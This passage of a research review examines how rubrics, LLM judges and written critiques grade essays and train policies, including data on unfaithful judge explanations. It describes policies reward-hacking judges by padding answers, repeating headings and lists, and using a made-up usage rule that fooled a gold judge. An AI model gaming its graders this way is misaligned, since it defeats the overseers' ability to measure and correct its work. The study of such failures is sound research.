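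Some rubrics explicitly reward surface features. Yang and colleagues print one for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. Some of its 16 criteria require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and at least two uses each of two medical synonyms. Another requires a brief, direct statement of the age range. A policy that learns from such rubrics to add headings and technical terms is doing what its developer rewarded. Late in training without dropout, the science answers all reached the maximum length, and the policies' responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

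No one has trained one policy on a judge's overall marks and another on the same judge's rubric scores, then compared how much longer their answers became. The closest evidence is that rubrics made Liu's non-reasoning judge more accurate but didn't stop policies from hacking it. On present evidence, separate criteria mostly give the policy a list to satisfy. They reduce the reward for surface features only if the list is specific, the criteria don't reward form, and the judge is accurate enough to apply them.

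Unlike a list of separate criteria, an overall mark lets a reader penalize a fault that nobody anticipated. A developer could keep this advantage by giving an answer credit for its criteria only if it also gets a good mark in a separate overall judgment. But that would bring back the overall mark's weakness, its link to length. In the TOEFL essays, the overall mark correlated more strongly with length than any of the six separate marks did.

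## Whether written critiques are accurate, explain the score and improve the work

Written comments can show a writer what to change, which an overall mark or a list of marks can't. Scoring software has produced such comments for decades, but some are wrong, and even a correct comment may describe something that had no effect on the score.

### Whether the comments are correct

Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, flags suspected errors in a student's text. Perelman reports that it finds about 25% of preposition errors and 40% of article errors, and that about 20% of its preposition flags and 10% of its article flags are wrong. *The Ups and Downs of Preposition Error Detection in ESL Writing* (Tetreault and Chodorow, 2008), one of three works he cites for prepositions, reports detecting close to 19% of the errors in a large set of student essays, with 16% of the flags wrong. Perelman's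 preposition figures may therefore come from a later version.

Either way, the software leaves most possible errors unflagged to avoid false alarms. Suppose an essay has 20 wrong prepositions. By Perelman's figures, Criterion would flag about six prepositions, five of them correctly, and miss the other 15 errors. A student can usually trust a flag, but an essay without flags may still contain many errors. Tetreault and Chodorow warn that relying on a single human rater can distort such figures, because a flag counts as false whenever that rater would have accepted the preposition.

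Language models comment on content as well as grammar, so they can be wrong in more ways. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) distinguishes comments that misread the student's work or the assignment, comments that contradict themselves, and comments that get facts wrong. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) counted errors in a model's comments on a mock statistics exam taken by 70 students. Although the instructors had given the model the correct answers, 167 of its 2,389 comments (7%) contained errors, an average of about 2.4 wrong comments per student. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research showing that comments calling a wrong answer right harm students most, because students find these errors harder to detect.

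*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of teachers' and models' comments on essays. It covers 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers on 448 school essays, and comments by six models on essays from the same assignments. A comment counted as accurate if it was true and didn't invent or misdiagnose a problem.

| Author of the comments | Rated accurate |
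|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.3% |
| Teachers | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.3% |

The teachers' comments were probably more accurate than these scores suggest, and the best models' comments may have been less accurate. Three small language models judged the comments, and a larger one, Claude Sonnet 5, settled most of their disagreements. Tan and colleagues read a sample of the disagreements and found that the small models had accepted comments saying something was missing when it was elsewhere in the essay. They had also rejected sound comments by teachers, including the terse correction "comma after to" and remarks about contradictions that only a reader of the whole essay would notice. Tan and colleagues kept the verdicts on which all three models agreed, so an invented fault that all three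 accepted would count as accurate. The scores of 100% therefore show only that GPT-5.2 and Gemini rarely make mistakes that other language models can detect.

Asking students can't establish whether critiques are accurate either. *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (2025) reports that most students rated a model's comments on their written arguments "mostly accurate" after each of two quizzes. But only about 47% had answered the underlying question correctly on the harder quiz, so many of them were poorly equipped to judge the comments.

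A critique that lists more faults isn't necessarily better. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, the models' comments identified more problems in graduate students' essays than human assessors' comments did. The extra problems could be real ones that the assessors skipped or trivial ones they chose to ignore, and counting them doesn't show which.

### Whether the critique gives the real reason for the score

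Researchers can find out what influenced a verdict by changing one thing and watching both the verdict and the explanation. Tapwal and colleagues did this with pairs of equivalent summaries. They padded one summary with redundant text or, in a separate test, made its tone more assertive. Five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared the summaries under three procedures:

| Procedure | Shift towards the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the padding | Shift towards the assertive summary | Explanations that echoed the tone |
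|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief explanation | 4–11 points | 30–55% | 4–11 points | 48–67% |
| Four criteria considered before the verdict | 9–14 points | 48–70% | 8–14 points | 50–70% |
| Evidence written down and locked before scoring | 0–2 points | 15–26% | 0–2 points | 18–26% |

An explanation echoed the padding if, for example, it praised the longer summary for its detail. Considering the four criteria made the judges easier to sway, perhaps because they could credit the padding under one criterion, completeness. Locking the evidence first almost removed the effect. Part of the improvement came from caution, since these judges also declared more ties, but a tie was the right answer here. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they measured the echoes automatically, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

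A person reading these explanations would at least learn that detail had counted, though not that the detail was repetition. Marioriyad and colleagues, who attached false labels to answers, found that explanations often left out the influence altogether. On factual questions, swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, and none of its explanations mentioned the dates. Two open-weight judges were more candid:

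| Judge and task | Shift towards the answer dated 2025 | Explanations that mentioned the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, factual questions | 37 points | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B, creative writing | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B, factual questions | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B, creative writing | 29 points | 5% |

Even these two almost never mentioned the dates when judging creative writing, although the dates still affected their choices. *The Silent Judge* (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found no explanation that mentioned a label in any condition. A date is not a surface feature of the answer. Marioriyad's judges also chose before they explained, and a critique written before the choice might be more honest. Still, developers who search written reasons for signs of bias will probably miss some of it.

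*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compared the reasons seven models gave for their marks with those of one certified rater, using 30 emails by American college students learning Chinese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasons were less similar to the rater's when their marks matched (0.57 on average) than when the marks were a point apart (0.62). OpenAI's o1 and GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. The opposite would be expected if equal marks came from shared reasons. However, the sample is small, and the similarity measure compares the general content of two passages, so it may not show whether two raters objected to the same sentence.

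Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for the reasons inside the scorer. They had 25 small models, none larger than about 10 billion parameters, score English texts by Taiwanese university students. Their method had three steps:

1. They took good answers and had another model damage each one on a single criterion, such as grammar.
2. They subtracted the scorer's average internal activity on the damaged versions from its activity on the originals. The difference gave a "direction" for that criterion.
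3. They pushed the scorer's activity along a direction while it marked a damaged answer, and recorded how the score changed.

If grammar had its own influence on the score, the grammar direction should repair the score of an answer with damaged grammar much better than the vocabulary direction does, but its advantage was only about 2% of the total effect. The models did represent the criteria differently on longer texts, but the score seemed to depend mostly on something the criteria shared. A scorer like this could correctly point out bad grammar and still be wrong that grammar explains the low mark. However, these models were not trained to follow instructions, and Huang and colleagues did not have them write comments. Each direction also came from only 5 to 12 answers, and larger commercial graders may work differently.

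### When a right verdict has the wrong reasons

A poor explanation attached to a correct score can do more harm to a policy in training than to a student. The student misses only a useful explanation, while the policy keeps adapting to whatever actually affects the grader's scores.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example. A user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and lists some advice, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The judge correctly prefers the first, but credits its bulleted list instead of its sympathy. Lai and colleagues measured how often this happened by comparing judges' reasons with reference reasons. These are their results on HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with reviews by people:

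| Judge | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro's low figure is hard to interpret, because the same model compiled the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. Elsewhere in the table, six judges with nearly equal accuracy differed greatly in how often their reasons were wrong, and gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in Liu's experiments, often chose correctly for the wrong reasons. Reasoning before the verdict usually helped. It cut GPT-5's share of wrong reasons from 20.5% to 11.7%, though it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 24.9% to 29.5%.

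Lai and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each of the first two judges in the table. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, following instructions and general ability, but the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed. The two judges also differ in size and training, so these runs don't prove that bad reasons caused the collapse.

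The explanation is still plausible. A judge that always prefers the answer with a bulleted list would be 75% accurate on a benchmark where that answer is better 75% of the time, about as accurate as the judges in the table. A policy could score well with it by putting a list in every answer, and once all eight answers in a group had one, the judge's scores would carry no information about quality. A judge that rewarded sympathy would still be useful at that point.

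Training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its share of wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share of wrong reasons fell to 29.2%. They report that policies trained against the improved judges did better in all four areas.

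Wang and colleagues, who compared o3's reasons with o3-mini's, also checked models' reasons against those of experts. They had 19 models list their five main reasons for each verdict, and matched each expert reason to at most one of the model's. Even the best models gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because the models listed five reasons and the experts gave up to seven. A model's reason can also be valid even if no expert listed it.

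Rewarding their own judge for its reasons as well as its verdicts raised its share from 25% to 37%. A policy trained against that judge gained 7% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. That gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because Liu's refusing policy also scored well there.

### What students change after automated comments

Correcting a spelling mistake and rethinking an argument are both revisions, but automated comments mostly ask for the first. Tan and colleagues classified what each comment asked the student to do:

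| Type of comment | Teachers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Asks for more text or detail | 18% | 28% |
| Supplies the correction | 25% | 56% |

A comment could belong to more than one type. The models rarely asked students to connect ideas across the essay, interpret their significance or evaluate their own writing. The teachers did this more often, though their comments were also mainly about mechanics. In a 1995 review, which the NCTE summarises, Mark Brock had already called the exclusive focus on surface features the most severe limitation of text-analysis software because it draws students away from meaning.

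Students do act on these comments when they revise. In a 2004 study of about 33,000 essays that American school students had submitted to Criterion, Yigal Attali found that roughly 70% were submitted only once. When students did revise, their error rates fell by about a quarter. They also added more of the parts that Criterion looks for, such as conclusions and supporting ideas. These additions may have improved the essays, but they also raise an e-rater score by themselves. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the students' next essays were better.

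Some comments encourage padding. According to Perelman, Criterion flags any paragraph with fewer than four sentences. A student can remove the flag by adding a sentence that says nothing new, which also raises e-rater's development measure.

Controlled studies are more encouraging about the overall effect. *Automated Feedback and Writing*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Fleckenstein, Liebenow and Meyer, combined 20 studies with 2,828 students. Automated feedback improved students' writing by an average of 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The results varied widely between studies, and none of the differences between types of student, software or outcome was statistically significant. The average therefore doesn't show whether students mostly corrected their language or also improved their arguments.

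The quality of the comments probably matters too. Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, trained language models to rate comments for specificity, helpfulness and validity. Small language models revised essays better when they were given the highly rated comments. But these small models stood in for students, and a language model follows a comment much more readily than a teenager does. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) cites a comparison of a language model's comments on computer science proofs with teaching assistants' comments. The language model's comments helped in some cases and did harm in others.

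### Training a policy on the words of a critique

Developers usually train a policy on the score alone, but they can also use the critique. The policy answers a prompt and revises its answer using a critique. Training then makes the revised answer more likely as a first attempt. Unlike a score of 4 out of 9, a critique can show which step was wrong.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer et al., 2023) used human-written comments to train a model to summarize. The model wrote several revisions in response to each comment, and the researchers trained it on the revision that best incorporated the comment. Combining this method with training on people's choices between pairs of summaries worked better than either alone, and produced summaries about as good as human ones. *Critique-GRPO*, a 2025 study, found that models that had stopped improving when trained on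 scores could correct some persistent failures after reading a critique. Training on both scores and revisions gave better results on reasoning problems than training on scores alone.

These results show that written critiques contain useful information that the score leaves out, but not that a policy trained this way is harder to mislead with surface features. Developers still need some way to choose among revisions, so a judge's preference for long answers can still affect training. Critiques may even speed up the problem, because a policy given the comment "add more detail" can lengthen its next answer at once, while a policy trained on scores has to learn by trial and error that longer answers do well.

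The critic can also learn surface features from its training. Tan and colleagues trained two small models to imitate teachers' comments. The models learned to ask questions in 41.5% of their comments, compared with 27% of the teachers', and to repeat stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?" That question suits almost any paragraph, so it can pass an automatic check without helping the student. Only 75% of the trained models' comments counted as accurate, a smaller share than before training.

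Tan and colleagues also tried training the models to prefer teachers' comments to their own. The styles differed so much that the models could tell the comments apart almost immediately, without learning what made a comment useful. Scalar graders have the same problem with length, though they assess essays rather than critiques.

### Critiques that help people find faults

A critique can be useful to a human overseer without explaining how a grader reached its score, as long as it points to a fault that the person can check.

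In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. The critiques helped even with summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the results suggested that they could detect flaws that they left out of their critiques.

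In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code had naturally occurring errors. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented some. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

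Later evidence suggests that the choice of critic matters at least as much as having one. In Wang and colleagues' example of the game advertisements, o3 and o3-mini reached the same verdict, but o3's critique would have led a person to real faults, while o3-mini's would have led them only to layout issues. A person who saw only the verdicts could not have told which critic deserved more trust.

People also have to read the critiques. In its reasoning, Liu's gold judge accepted a made-up usage rule that anyone who knew the actual rules could have spotted in seconds. No one could read every critique in a training run, but a small sample would have been enough because the policy used that trick so consistently.
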